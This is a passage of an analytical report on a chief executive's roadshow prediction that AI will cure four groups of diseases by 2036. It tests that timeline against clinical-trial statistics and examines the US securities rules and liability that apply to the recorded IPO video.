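Shortly before Anthropic rang the opening bell at the Nasdaq, Amodei spoke about his father, Riccardo, who died of an illness that became far more curable soon afterwards. Singh, drawing on The Guardian's live account of the ceremony, reports that the cure rate rose to roughly 95% within a few years. In an earlier podcast interview, Amodei had said the improvement came three or four years after his father's death.

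His father's illness explains much of why he cares how fast medicine moves, and it makes it less likely that the disease prediction was only a sales line. But it illustrates a more modest goal than the one in the video. A treatment arrived and most patients began to survive, but people still get the disease and about one in twenty of them isn't cured, so it doesn't yet meet the standard of "relics of the past".

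Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* (2026) quotes more from remarks that Anthropic shared after the debut, probably from the same speech. Amodei said that powerful enough AI, working with people, could fit a century of scientific and medical progress into a decade. He said researchers in fields such as drug design and cancer genetics were finding that Claude let them do some of their work in a fraction of the time. But he said "all we have are early results". Experiments and clinical trials would still take time, he added, even if AI could speed them up a great deal.

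A century of progress in ten years is a tenfold speed-up. At that rate, a treatment that was four years away would arrive in about five months, which would have been in time for many families like Amodei's. This is a huge claim, but smaller than the one in the video. Over the last hundred years, medicine produced antibiotics, most vaccines and open-heart surgery, and cut the American death rate from heart disease by more than half from its peak. Heart disease is still the country's leading cause of death, and another century of progress might or might not cure it.

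Amodei was also clearer that morning that good results depend on safety. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes him as saying there is a "gigantic difference" between how AI will go if safety gets little attention and how it will go if safety is an obsession. In the remarks Open Magazine quotes, he promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident its systems were safe, and would not "bend to either business or political pressure". Keeping that promise could require Anthropic to stop and wait, which could delay the cures beyond the ten-year deadline.

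The November speech is therefore much closer to the prospectus than to the video. Amodei has also been careful in his own writing. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, the timeline started only once powerful AI existed, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026). The caution in the prospectus therefore can't all have come from lawyers, which weakens the defence that Amodei was simply saying what he really thinks in the video. He may have left the condition about powerful AI out of the video because he thinks such AI is nearly here. If so, investors needed to be told that, because the whole timeline depends on it.

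The timing was unfortunate for Anthropic because investors in the offering had placed their orders before Amodei spoke more cautiously. He made the strong prediction on 10 November, while the banks were collecting orders, and spoke about early results and slow trials on the 19th, the morning after Anthropic set the price. People who bought on the Nasdaq that day could have heard the more careful version first.

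### No correction so far

As of early December, neither Amodei nor Anthropic seems to have withdrawn or explained the sentence about the four diseases. His speech on 19 November comes closest to clarifying it, but he didn't mention the video or the deadline in the reported parts, so someone who knew only the video would have no reason to think he was qualifying it.

Anthropic commented to Business Insider for its story on the video. In 박's Korean summary of the story, a representative said only that the purpose of the company's San Francisco laboratory was to explore how AI can support basic biological research.

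Some of the softer wording came from journalists. EconoTimes wrote that the diseases could become "no longer major unsolved challenges for medicine", which is about the mildest fair reading of "relics of the past". Anthropic could have adopted similar wording during the nine days between the video and the first trade, which would have brought the prediction much closer to the company's prospectus.

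## Testing the timeline against how treatments reach patients

Amodei gave no reasons for his deadline in the reported parts of the video. His October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, is still the fullest case for the deadline.

### The case for ten years

The essay is about what Amodei calls "powerful AI", which he sums up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He has in mind a virtual biologist rather than software for analysing data. It would choose experiments, tell robots or people how to run them, and invent new methods.

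Amodei thinks this would help so much because a few major discoveries, about one a year by his estimate, account for more than half of all progress in biology. They are usually new ways to measure or alter living things. The same people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. He expects far more talent, working on many problems at once, to raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold, which would give medicine 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

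The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks because part of the 25 years was spent waiting for data. In 2005, researchers worked out what CRISPR was for by matching pieces of it to the DNA of viruses, which they couldn't have done until other people had sequenced enough viruses. Still, it's hard to believe that thousands of tireless expert biologists would make little difference.

Amodei also says several things would slow AI down. Cells take days to grow, animal experiments take months, and studies in people take years. Biological data are noisy, and the body is so complex that changing one part affects others. Some experiments also have to follow others, so he doubts that even powerful AI could fit a century of progress into one year.

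Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The statistics support this. Suppose researchers want a 90% chance of detecting a drug's effect on survival, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. They have to wait for about 840 deaths among the trial's patients if the drug cuts the death rate by 20%, but only about 22 if it cuts the rate by 75%. Amodei points to the Covid vaccines, which took nine months, and thinks a really good drug could get through in about a year.

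Cancer has precedents too. Doctors first gave imatinib, a pill for one type of leukaemia, to patients in June 1998, and it worked so well that US regulators approved it in May 2001.

But a large effect doesn't shorten every trial. Pfizer needed only 170 infections to show that its Covid vaccine worked, and it had them within four months because the virus was spreading so widely. If a disease takes ten years to appear, researchers have to wait however good the drug is. Small trials also miss rare harms. To have a 95% chance of seeing a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand, researchers need about 3,000 patients.

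Amodei calls the predictions in his October 2024 essay guesses, and their dates depend on when powerful AI arrives, which he thought could be as early as 2026 or much later. On what he called an aggressive timeline, the medical advances would arrive 7 to 12 years after the essay, between October 2031 and October 2036. The deadline in the video is November 2036, so he seems to have given investors the essay's fast scenario without saying it was the fast one. If powerful AI arrives in 2029, the advances would arrive between 2034 and 2039 by the same reasoning.

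Amodei had made a softer version of the forecast in September. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reported him as predicting that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years, but by November he had dropped the qualifiers "could", "help" and "most".

### What AI has done for drugs so far

The best evidence from patients concerns rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target protein and design the molecule, and had a candidate in about 18 months. In a mid-stage trial published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres among the 18 on the highest dose and fell by an average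 of 20 among the 17 on placebo.

This result is promising, but the trial was very small and its main purpose was to check safety. The margins of error for the two groups overlap, and some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems. Insilico began the project around 2019. Even with unusually fast discovery, it took about six years to publish results from 71 people, and the large trial that regulators normally want was still to come.

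Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, is further along. Chemists at Nimbus Therapeutics found it with software from Schrödinger that combines physics simulations with machine learning, so people disagree about whether to call it an AI drug. In December 2025 its owner, Takeda, reported success in two final-stage trials, with more than half of patients at least 90% better after 16 weeks. Psoriasis trials can be quick because doctors can see within months whether the skin has cleared.

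Some attempts have also failed. Recursion, which uses AI to look for new uses for molecules, tested one molecule on 62 people with a disorder of the brain's blood vessels. It dropped the drug in May 2025 when longer follow-up didn't confirm the early signs of benefit.

Jayatunga and colleagues counted AI-discovered molecules from across the field that had finished a trial stage by the end of 2023. In the first stage, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 succeeded, well above the usual rate. In the second, which tests whether a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, close to the rate drug companies achieve without AI, though ten molecules are too few for a reliable comparison. AI may so far be better at designing molecules that people can tolerate than at identifying molecules that will treat a disease.

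Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, expects much more. According to Ramesh, he said AI could cut the time it takes to develop a new drug from typically about ten years to months or even weeks. DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, which helps chemists see what a drug has to fit. But Hassabis also said that knowing the shape is only part of the job, since researchers still have to find out whether a compound works and is safe.

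### The calendar

A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials in people. Phase 1 tests safety in a small group, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. A regulator then reviews the results.

The American trade group BIO found that in the decade to 2020, phase 1 trials took 2.3 years on average, phase 2 took 3.6, phase 3 took 3.3 and regulatory review took 1.3, for a total of 10.5 years. Finding a molecule and testing it in animals takes another 5.5 years before that, according to a standard industry estimate from 2010.

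The table shows a drug programme that starts on the day of the video and moves at three different speeds. In the middle column, AI finds a perfect candidate immediately and the developer skips animal testing, which no regulator would allow. In the last column, discovery is also immediate, but the drug goes through a year of safety tests, trials that take half the usual time and a fast eight-month review.

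| Stage finished | Typical speed | No time before human trials | Instant discovery, trials twice as fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery and animal tests | May 2032 | November 2026 | November 2027 |
| Phase 1 | August 2034 | February 2029 | January 2029 |
| Phase 2 | April 2038 | October 2032 | October 2030 |
| Phase 3 | July 2041 | January 2036 | June 2032 |
| Approval | November 2042 | May 2037 | February 2033 |
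| Compared with November 2036 | 6 years late | 6 months late | 3 years 9 months early |

If trials ran at their typical speed, a drug would miss the deadline even if AI did all the laboratory work instantly. Removing the 5.5 years of laboratory work from a 16-year process would make it only about one and a half times as fast. AI has to speed up the trials to meet the deadline.

Some people who replied to Amodei on X made the same calculation. In a post that Marcus collected, Rich Law wrote that a drug needs five to eight years in the clinic. Another account looked at the 20 most recently approved drugs and found a median of 10 years from the first human dose to approval, with a mean of 14. The sample is small and the source is anonymous, but the median is close to BIO's average. The account concluded that any miracle drug would already have to be in trials or very close to them.

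Trials could go faster. The Cancer Letter, a news publication on cancer research and policy, reports that Anthony Letai, head of the US National Cancer Institute, considers 150 days too long to get a cancer trial started and wants hospitals to accept a little more risk. Cutting each start-up from 150 days to 30 would save almost a year for a drug that goes through three trials. Anthropic's founders told investors that its work can cut the writing of trial reports "from months to minutes", as Constantin reported. Neither change shortens the time researchers must follow patients to learn how many have tumours that grow back.

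The last column therefore assumes much of the speedup Amodei predicts, but not all of it. In the essay, he thinks a drug could take about one year in all, with a few attempts, which would leave time for several failures before 2036. But imatinib, one of the most obviously effective cancer drugs ever made, took almost three years from first patient to approval. Halving the length of every trial across four groups of diseases would already be an extraordinary reform.

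Even at the speed in the last column, researchers would need to start with the right molecule by August 2030 to have it approved by the deadline, so a discovery that powerful AI makes in 2032 would come too late.

Amodei's tenfold speed-up would mostly increase the number of discoveries scientists make, and would do less to shorten the time each one takes to reach patients. Ten times as many drugs could go through trials at the same time if there were enough patients to test them on. Only about 7% of American cancer patients join a treatment trial today, so more could take part, but they would have to be recruited.

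### The odds of failure

The calendar applies only if the drug works, and most don't. In BIO's figures, 52% of drugs pass phase 1, 28.9% of those pass phase 2, and 57.8% of those pass phase 3. Regulators approve 90.6% of the drugs that pass all three. Multiplying the four rates gives 7.9%, or about one approval for every 13 drugs that enter human trials. The odds are below average in every group that Amodei named.

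| Field | Chance of approval from phase 1 | Drugs started per approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All diseases | 7.9% | 13 |
| Psychiatry | 7.3% | 14 |
| Neurology, including Alzheimer's | 5.9% | 17 |
| Cancer | 5.3% | 19 |
| Heart and blood vessels | 4.8% | 21 |

AI might improve these odds a lot. The chance of approval is about 18% if we use Jayatunga and colleagues' results for the first two phases and the usual rates after that. This is close to the 16% that the head of Novartis thinks AI could achieve. But the 18% figure depends heavily on four successes out of ten.

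Approval also requires much less than a cure. Regulators approve cancer drugs that add a few months of life, as Amodei complains. Doctors recognise more than 200 types of cancer. If each took only one new drug to treat, and every approved drug were a cure, companies would need to start about 3,800 candidates at today's success rate, or about 1,100 at the better rate. The real number could be smaller if one treatment works on many cancers, or much larger if tumours keep becoming resistant.

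### From an approved cure to a rare disease

Hepatitis C shows what happens after scientists find a cure. The virus spreads through blood and slowly damages the liver. Chemists at Pharmasset made the drug sofosbuvir in 2007, and US regulators approved it in December 2013. Patients take it as tablets with other drugs for two or three months, and more than 95% are cured.

Nine years after the approval, the World Health Organization estimated that 50 million people still had hepatitis C. About a million people caught it each year, and some 240,000 died of it in 2022. Only about one in five infected people had received the treatment. Most of the others did not know they were infected, because the virus can go unnoticed for decades. Price mattered too, since a course cost $84,000 in the United States when the drug came out.

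Millions of people in the United States, a rich country, still have hepatitis C. This counts against a little-discussed claim in Amodei's essay that medicines, once they exist, generally reach the people who need them. He does treat poor countries as a separate problem, and he calls it "another thing" to eradicate a disease after developing a cure.

Egypt, a more hopeful example, had one of the highest infection rates in the world, at about 10% of the population. The government bought cheap generic tablets, screened tens of millions of people and treated more than four million, and the rate fell to 0.38% in a little over a decade. So a country can make a disease rare quickly if it has a simple cure, a cheap test and a determined health service. But Egypt still took longer than the three years and nine months between approval and Amodei's deadline in the table's fastest column.

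AI could also help here, for example by finding undiagnosed patients in medical records or making drugs cheaper to produce. It would help less with people who distrust a treatment or can't get to a clinic. Amodei has said he is less confident about problems like these than about the science.

### Cancer

According to EconoTimes, Amodei said in the essay that he hoped to eliminate most cancers, though some rare or difficult ones might persist. He did not repeat that exception in the video.

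An article in The Argument suggests that cancer could count as cured if people who have had it are as likely to be alive after five years as people who never had it. By that standard, patients would have to receive the new treatments by November 2031 for anyone to know by the deadline that they were cured. In the fastest column of the table, the treatment isn't approved until 2033.

Prevention gets around some of this, and it has worked very well against cervical cancer. In 2006, US regulators approved the first vaccine against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer. Researchers in Scotland later found no cases of cervical cancer among women who had been fully vaccinated at age 12 or 13. Yet about 350,000 women worldwide died of the disease in 2022, many because they were already adults when the vaccine came out or lived where few girls got it.

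Better treatment can even increase the number of people living with a cancer. Far more people have chronic myeloid leukaemia now than in the 1990s, because patients who used to die within a few years now take a pill, imatinib, and live into old age. The drug is a great success, but it hasn't eliminated the disease.

### Alzheimer's disease

EconoTimes reports that the essay emphasised prevention for Alzheimer's because existing damage could be hard to undo. Tens of millions of people already have the disease, so prevention alone could not make it a relic by 2036 unless most of them had died by then.

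The best current Alzheimer's drugs slow the decline slightly. In the main trial of lecanemab, with 1,795 patients, those on the drug got worse 27% more slowly over 18 months than those on placebo, a difference of less than half a point on an 18-point scale. A much better drug would show its effect sooner, so Amodei's point about large effects supports his prediction most here.

It helps less with prevention. Alzheimer's begins in the brain 15 to 20 years before symptoms appear, so a trial in healthy people takes years to show whether a treatment prevents it. Blood tests that detect the early changes could shorten the wait, if regulators accept that better test results predict a healthier brain later. They would need good evidence, because plausible ideas about Alzheimer's often fail. In November 2025 Novo Nordisk reported that semaglutide, its diabetes and weight-loss drug, had not slowed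 the disease in two trials with about 3,800 patients.

### Heart disease

Medicine already has more powerful tools for heart disease than for the other groups, including pills for blood pressure and cholesterol, stents and surgery. The essay's aim for heart disease, which EconoTimes describes as better treatments, was also the most modest. In the video, Amodei spoke of heart disease in the same terms as the others.

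In November 2025 CRISPR Therapeutics published results from 15 people who had received a single gene-editing infusion meant to switch off a gene in the liver. Among those given the highest dose, "bad" cholesterol fell by about half. If the treatment is safe and its effect lasts for life, receiving it once in early adulthood could prevent many heart attacks.

But it would prevent most of them decades later, because arteries clog slowly. Showing that a drug prevents heart attacks also takes very large trials. Amgen tested its cholesterol drug evolocumab on 27,564 patients for about two years and found that it reduced heart attacks, strokes and similar events by 15%. People who are 60 today have had narrowing arteries for much of their lives, so a cure that works by 2036 would have to repair those arteries. Lowering cholesterol would also do little for the kinds of heart disease that don't come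 from cholesterol.

### Mental illness

On mental illness, the essay's prediction is nearly as bold as the video's. Amodei guesses that scientists working without AI would be on track to cure or prevent most of it within a century, and that AI could therefore shorten this to five to ten years. He expects part of the help to come from research on artificial neural networks, which are much easier to experiment on than brains. The century estimate is the weak point, because nobody knows whether researchers would succeed in that time without AI. If they wouldn't, a tenfold speed-up would not achieve the goal within ten years.

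Clinical trials can be short. The company Karuna tested Cobenfy, the first schizophrenia drug in decades to work in a new way, in five-week trials, and regulators approved it in September 2024. But Eli Lilly had tested its main ingredient in people in the 1990s, and side effects held it back until someone thought of adding a second drug to block them. That supports Amodei's view that people often come up with good ideas later than they could have. A good idea can still fall far short of a cure, though, since Cobenfy eases symptoms and patients have to keep taking it.

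There is no blood test or scan for depression or schizophrenia, so researchers can't easily check whether a drug has fixed the underlying problem, or even whether everyone in a trial has the same one. Abuse, bereavement and poverty also contribute to mental illness, and no drug removes them. The writer Alheli Picazo replied on X, "That's not how mental illness works", in a post Marcus reproduced.

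### What doctors and drug makers objected to

Most experts who rejected the deadline think AI will be good for medicine. Karl Lauterbach, a physician and former German health minister, accepted that using AI against cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness could bring benefits, but called a cure within ten years impossible. According to the Chinese translation of his post in Sina's *Anthropic CEO：AI或在十年内攻克癌症、心脏病、精神疾病* (2026), he also wondered whether people like Amodei know nothing about medicine or are deliberately misleading the public. The first possibility is easy to rule out, because Amodei worked as a biologist and discusses most of these obstacles in his essay.

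Topol also called the timeline impossible, and he seems unlikely to be hostile to AI. He studies its use in health care and calls himself a Hassabis superfan in The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets*.

In the post that Marcus reproduced, Ricks, the Eli Lilly chief, gave two reasons for his doubts: "the map of biology is still largely a blank page", and proof from randomised trials takes the longest. He expected progress to be "steady and incremental". His reasons match the two weak points in the timeline, which requires AI to find the right molecule soon, while much of the biology is still unknown, and then requires trials to go much faster than they ever have across so many diseases.

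Emilia Javorsky, a physician-scientist, argues in the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer* that complicated biology, poor data and bad incentives hold back cancer research more than a shortage of intelligence does. Amodei accepts the first two obstacles but expects intelligence to overcome them, for instance by inventing better measuring tools. They disagree about how quickly that can happen, and nobody has tested who is right. Both organizations have an interest in the answer, since the institute campaigns against the race to build superintelligent AI and Anthropic has a reason to believe in the benefits.

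Press coverage of the dispute has also cited Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, but he was answering someone else's claim. Ramesh reports that Leiden told The Wall Street Journal "That's complete BS" about the idea that AI could cure 90% of human diseases within seven years, which is far more diseases in less time than Amodei predicted. Leiden's evidence is still relevant to Amodei's prediction. Vertex had tried out about 50 AI companies on a database of 10,000 compounds, and none had produced a working drug on its own. This is useful evidence from a serious buyer, but it concerns the tools of the past few years, and Amodei's argument depends on much stronger ones.

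*Cure for certain cancers is ‘realistic’ goal in next decade* (Stabile, 2026) reported in June that a drug industry leader thought some cancers, though not all, could be curable by the mid-2030s. In reply to Amodei's prediction, Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a cancer drug company, said that a drug entering trials now would reach patients in the 2030s. He thought it realistic to turn advanced cancer into something people live with, like HIV.

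## Which rules govern a recorded roadshow video

Amodei gave his deadline in a video meant to sell shares, so the video had to comply with US rules on share offerings. The Securities Act of 1933 restricts when and how a company can make an offer and what it can say. The limits on timing and form apply even to accurate statements, as the SEC (2005) noted in its securities offering reform, which rewrote many of these rules.

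### Gun-jumping

Congress wanted investors to base their decisions on the prospectus, so it restricted other ways of promoting the shares. Promoting them too early or in the wrong form is called "gun-jumping".

A company generally can't offer shares to the public before it files its registration statement. Since 2019, companies have been able to gauge interest from large institutional investors before filing, but that exception doesn't cover a video for the general public. After filing, a company can make oral offers, which is why roadshows start at this stage. Under the original rules, any written offer it made before the SEC declared the statement effective had to be a formal prospectus.

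The SEC counts publicity that stirs up interest in a company's shares as an "offer", even if it doesn't mention a price or a sale. In 2004, *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's IPO. Google added the interview to its prospectus and warned that it might have to buy shares back. In 2011, just after Groupon filed to go public, co-founder Eric Lefkofsky told a reporter that the company would be "wildly profitable". Groupon later told investors in its registration statement to disregard the remark.

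Investors who buy shares through an unlawful offer can sue within a year to return them and recover their money with interest. They don't have to prove that anyone misled them. In an offering as large as Anthropic's, even a technical mistake could be very expensive if the shares fell well below the offer price.

Anthropic's early announcements were appropriately restrained. It issued its June notice under Rule 135, which lets a company announce a planned offering and say little else. When it filed publicly on 26 October, Anthropic (2026) said it would make the offering "only by means of a prospectus".

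Amodei's August post about curing cancer appeared before the public filing, when the limits on company statements were strictest. A confidential draft doesn't count as a filing for this purpose. Even then, a company's statement isn't an illegal offer if it comes more than 30 days before the filing and doesn't mention the share sale. The post came 72 days before the filing, and the reported parts don't mention the sale. If Anthropic had released its investor video in mid-October, it could have faced serious legal trouble.

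### The free writing prospectus

By 2005 companies were communicating by email and on websites, and the SEC thought the old limits on written offers kept useful information from investors. It created a category called the free writing prospectus for written offers made outside the formal prospectus. In the Securities Act, "prospectus" means almost any written or broadcast offer of shares, not just the long legal document most people think of.

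The reform gave large, established public companies the most freedom. They can use a free writing prospectus at any time, even before filing. A company going public has to file first. According to Practical Law (2011), the company's preliminary prospectus must also include a price range before the company can use written roadshow material.

Anthropic's October prospectus had no price range, so the company couldn't have released the video with it.

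Anthropic added one on 10 November, the earliest day its roadshow could begin. Securities Law Blog notes that "emerging growth companies", a category for smaller companies, must publish their confidential filings at least 15 days before a roadshow. Anthropic is too big for that category, but SEC staff set the same condition for larger companies that use confidential review. Anthropic's roadshow began exactly 15 days after its public filing.

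### Live presentations and recordings

The SEC treats a recorded video as a written communication, even if it contains no text. Its 2005 definition of a "graphic communication" includes videotapes, emails and websites, and all graphic communications count as written. A presentation given live to a live audience counts as oral, even if people watch it over the internet. The SEC reasoned that live communication is less permanent.

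If Amodei spoke with Jamie Dimon in front of a live audience, the conversation was an oral communication, even if it was also shown by video link in another room. If JPMorgan recorded it and later sent the recording to investors, the recording would be a written communication. Slides shown only during a live roadshow are part of the oral presentation, but slides that the company lets people download separately are written communications.

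Broadcasting is different. A live television interview with a chief executive counts as written, because the company can't control how many people see it.

Anthropic's video was clearly a free writing prospectus because the company posted it as a recording on its own website. Anthropic also took part in the video, so it was responsible for meeting the conditions.

Nothing suggests that NIK, who posted the clip on X, was working for Anthropic or the banks. Anthropic would have been more responsible for the post if it had paid for it or linked to it from the offering website, because the SEC treats an offer on a linked site as the company's own. Anthropic was responsible for the sentence in its original video, but probably not for NIK's caption that the diseases "will be cured".

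### The conditions in Rule 433

Rule 433 sets the conditions for using a free writing prospectus. It defines a roadshow as an offer that includes a presentation about the offering by one or more of the company's managers and discusses the company, its management or the shares. Anthropic's video clearly meets this definition, which applies to the whole presentation, so the rule covers Amodei's few seconds on disease as well as the chapter on finances.

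| Condition | Anthropic's video | Met? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company has filed a registration statement | Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October | Yes |
| The preliminary prospectus has a price range | Anthropic set a range of $70 to $78 on 10 November | Yes |
| Viewers get the prospectus or a link to it | The video's web page has a documents section | Apparently |
| Nothing in the video conflicts with the registration statement | Amodei was more certain about cures than the prospectus | Probably |
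| The video carries a legend directing viewers to the prospectus | Press reports don't describe any opening notice | Unknown, but likely |
| The company files the video or opens a version to everyone | Anthropic posted it on a public website | Apparently |
| The company keeps a copy for three years if it doesn't file one | Anthropic has not discussed its records | Unknown |

Of these conditions, the ban on conflicts bears most directly on the disease prediction. A company can add information that isn't in its registration statement, as long as it doesn't conflict with the statement. The prospectus apparently gives no date for cures, so Amodei could add one. It is less clear whether he could predict that the diseases "will be" relics when Anthropic had written only that AI would "potentially" cure them.

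The two statements can both be true, because a chief executive can expect something that is possible. A strict reader could still call them conflicting, because they would give an investor very different ideas of how likely cures are. The conflict would be much clearer if Amodei had given a revenue figure that differed from the prospectus's, or had announced that Anthropic would sell its own medicines after it had told investors it wouldn't.

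Anthropic can also point to the web page, where it stated directly above the video that AI, "if managed well", could bring cures "within reach". People who watched the video there could see this more careful version, but those who saw only the clip on X could not.

The prediction therefore probably adds to the prospectus rather than conflicting with it. The two would clearly conflict if the risk factors said, for instance, that Anthropic did not expect AI to produce cures within ten years, but nobody has reported such a warning.

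Avoiding a conflict does not settle whether the prediction was misleading, which is a separate legal question.

The legend is a standard notice that must tell viewers that the company has filed a registration statement, that they should read the prospectus before investing, and how to get it free. Recorded roadshows usually open with a screen of legal text, and with 22 banks involved, Anthropic's lawyers are unlikely to have left the legend out. The legal notice at the bottom of the web page might not be enough on its own, because the legend has to be part of the free writing prospectus, and someone could watch the whole 42-minute video without scrolling down.

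Companies can't use the legend to avoid responsibility for what they say. In 2005 the SEC barred them from disclaiming the accuracy of a free writing prospectus, telling investors not to rely on it, or denying that it is an offer. Anthropic included the words "does not constitute an offer" in its press release of 10 November. That wording is normal in a short announcement but would have been improper in the video released the same day.

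A company that made a reasonable effort to comply can fix a missing legend by adding it and sending the corrected version to the same audience. The SEC also lets companies correct honest mistakes in filing and record-keeping, but it provides no similar remedy for information that conflicts with the registration statement.

### Why the video was open to everyone

Most companies don't have to file a recorded roadshow with the SEC. But under Rule 433(d)(8), a company must file one if it is selling common shares and wasn't already required to report to the SEC when it filed the registration statement. The company is exempt if it makes at least one version available online to everyone, without restriction.

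Anthropic had never sold shares to the public, and it stated on the cover of its registration statement that there had been no public market for them. It therefore had to either file the video or let everyone watch it.

The public version must be what the rule calls a "bona fide electronic road show". It must include a presentation by management, cover the same general subjects as any other recorded version, and come out no later than the others. The wording doesn't have to match, so Anthropic could have shown fund managers a longer recording with more detail on medicine. No such version is publicly known.

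The SEC adopted this exemption because roadshows had traditionally been meetings for institutional investors, where managers might say things that ordinary investors never heard. An advisory committee set up by the two main US stock markets had recommended requiring companies to publish a version of every IPO roadshow. The SEC gave companies a good reason to publish one but did not require it.

The exemption explains much of why companies going public post these videos online. They make the recordings for fund managers, who like being able to watch whenever they want. Posting a finished recording publicly costs very little, while filing it would put a lasting record in EDGAR, the SEC's public database, where competitors and lawyers could find it years later. The exemption doesn't explain why companies make recordings at all, since they could also avoid the filing requirement by holding only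 live meetings.

It also doesn't explain how much effort Anthropic put into its website, which has a section called "How to participate". The company evidently wanted the public to buy shares, and a polished video was a good way to reach them, because someone who had never read a prospectus might well watch a chief executive talk about ending cancer.

The exemption covers only the roadshow. Other sales material on the website, such as the founders' letter, might count as a separate free writing prospectus. SEC staff guidance generally requires a company to file its own free writing prospectuses even if the same information is already in the registration statement. Coverage of the offering doesn't make clear whether Anthropic filed any of this material separately.

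If Anthropic relied on the exemption, it did not have to file a transcript on EDGAR, and it can take the video down now that the sale is over. This helps explain why the wording of Amodei's prediction comes from press reports and a viewer's transcription. Anthropic would still have to keep a copy until about November 2029, and the SEC could ask to see it.

### The SEC's proposals in 2026

On 19 May 2026, SEC Chairman Paul Atkins announced two sets of proposed rules as part of a campaign to "Make IPOs Great Again". The number of companies listed in the United States had fallen from more than 8,000 in 1996 to roughly 4,000 in 2024, and Atkins wanted to encourage more companies to go public and stay public.

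One proposal would reduce disclosure for more than 80% of public companies, depending on their size, but Anthropic would be far too large to benefit. The other, on registered offerings, would let almost any newly public company immediately use a short registration form to sell more shares. Companies now usually have to wait a year to use that form.

Neither change would remove the Rule 433 conditions that applied to Anthropic's video. Both were still proposals on 30 October, when opponents urged Atkins to withdraw them, and the SEC does not appear to have adopted either by early December. New federal rules normally take effect at least 30 days after publication, so even one adopted in early November would probably have come too late for an offering that closed on the 20th. Atkins can argue for looser gun-jumping rules, but changing them requires a commission vote.

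Anthropic will have more freedom if it sells shares again later. After about a year of regular reporting, a public company of its size can normally become what the SEC calls a "well-known seasoned issuer". Anthropic could then release a video like this one before filing a registration statement for the new shares, though the video's content would still have to meet certain conditions.

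## Deciding whether a prediction in an IPO can lead to liability

A company can follow every rule on publishing a roadshow video and still owe investors money if the video misled them. No court has ruled on Amodei's sentence about the four diseases, so any conclusion about liability has to be inferred from the statutes and from rulings about other companies. A judge would start with the law the investor sued under.

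### Three laws an investor could use

The U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, which lawyers call Section 11, covers false statements of important facts in a registration statement and the omission of facts that investors needed to avoid being misled. Buyers can sue the company, everyone who signed the document, the directors and the underwriters. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them, and the company can't defend itself by showing that it was careful.

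The video is a free writing prospectus, which isn't part of the registration statement, so Section 11 doesn't apply to Amodei's sentence. Section 11 does apply to the prospectus's sentence on medicine, but the word "potentially" makes that sentence hard to challenge.

The better fit is Section 12(a)(2), in the U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities arising in connection with prospectuses and communications*. It applies to a sale made "by means of a prospectus or oral communication", which covers both the video and Amodei's conversation with Jamie Dimon. The buyer must show that the communication contained a false or misleading statement about an important fact, and that he didn't know the truth. To avoid liability, the seller must then prove that it didn't know the statement was false or misleading and couldn't have found out with reasonable care. Most courts don't require buyers to have relied on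 the statement, so an investor who never watched the video might still be able to sue over it.

In *Gustafson v. Alloyd* (1995), the Supreme Court limited this law to public offerings, and most courts since then have allowed only people who bought in the offering itself to sue under it. Someone who bought on the Nasdaq after trading began would usually have to rely on another law.

Anthropic counts as a seller under Section 12(a)(2), even though the banks sold the shares to the public, because a 2005 SEC rule treats a company as a seller in its own offering. Amodei might count as one too, because the Supreme Court held in *Pinter v. Dahl* (1988) that a person who urges others to buy for his own financial gain can be a seller. He appeared in the roadshow video, and *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the seven co-founders sold nearly $2 billion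 of their own stock.

Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general rule against fraud, covers statements made in connection with any purchase or sale of shares, so people who bought on the Nasdaq can sue under it. Winning is much harder, though, because the investor has to prove that the speaker intended to deceive or was reckless. The investor also has to offer strong evidence of this at the start of the case, before getting access to the company's emails.

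| | Section 11 | Section 12(a)(2) | Rule 10b-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covers the video | No | Yes | Yes |
| Buyer must prove intent or recklessness | No | No | Yes |
| Buyer must prove reliance | Usually not | Usually not | Yes, though courts often presume it |
| Cause of the loss | Defendant must show that something else caused it | Defendant must show that something else caused it | Buyer must show that the deception caused it |
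| Last date to sue | Three years after the public offering | Three years after the sale | Five years after the violation |

### Why the statutory safe harbor does not apply

In 1995 Congress decided companies needed protection from lawsuits over honest forecasts that turned out wrong. The statutory safe harbor protects a forward-looking statement from private suits if the company identifies it as one and adds meaningful warnings, or if the investor can't prove the speaker knew it was false.

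Anthropic couldn't use this protection on 10 November. The U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* covers only companies that already have to file regular reports with the SEC when they make the statement, and Anthropic was not yet a public company. The U.S. Code also excludes any statement "made in connection with an initial public offering". The matching safe harbor for fraud claims has the same exclusion, so Anthropic couldn't use it against an investor who sued under Rule 10b-5 either.

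The usual reason given for the exclusion is that a company going public has no record of public forecasts that investors could check. It also has an unusually strong motive to exaggerate.

If Amodei repeats the sentence on a call with shareholders in 2027, he will probably have much better protection. Even then, an investor could argue that the safe harbor covers only forecasts about a company's finances, plans and products, not a prediction about the end of heart disease.

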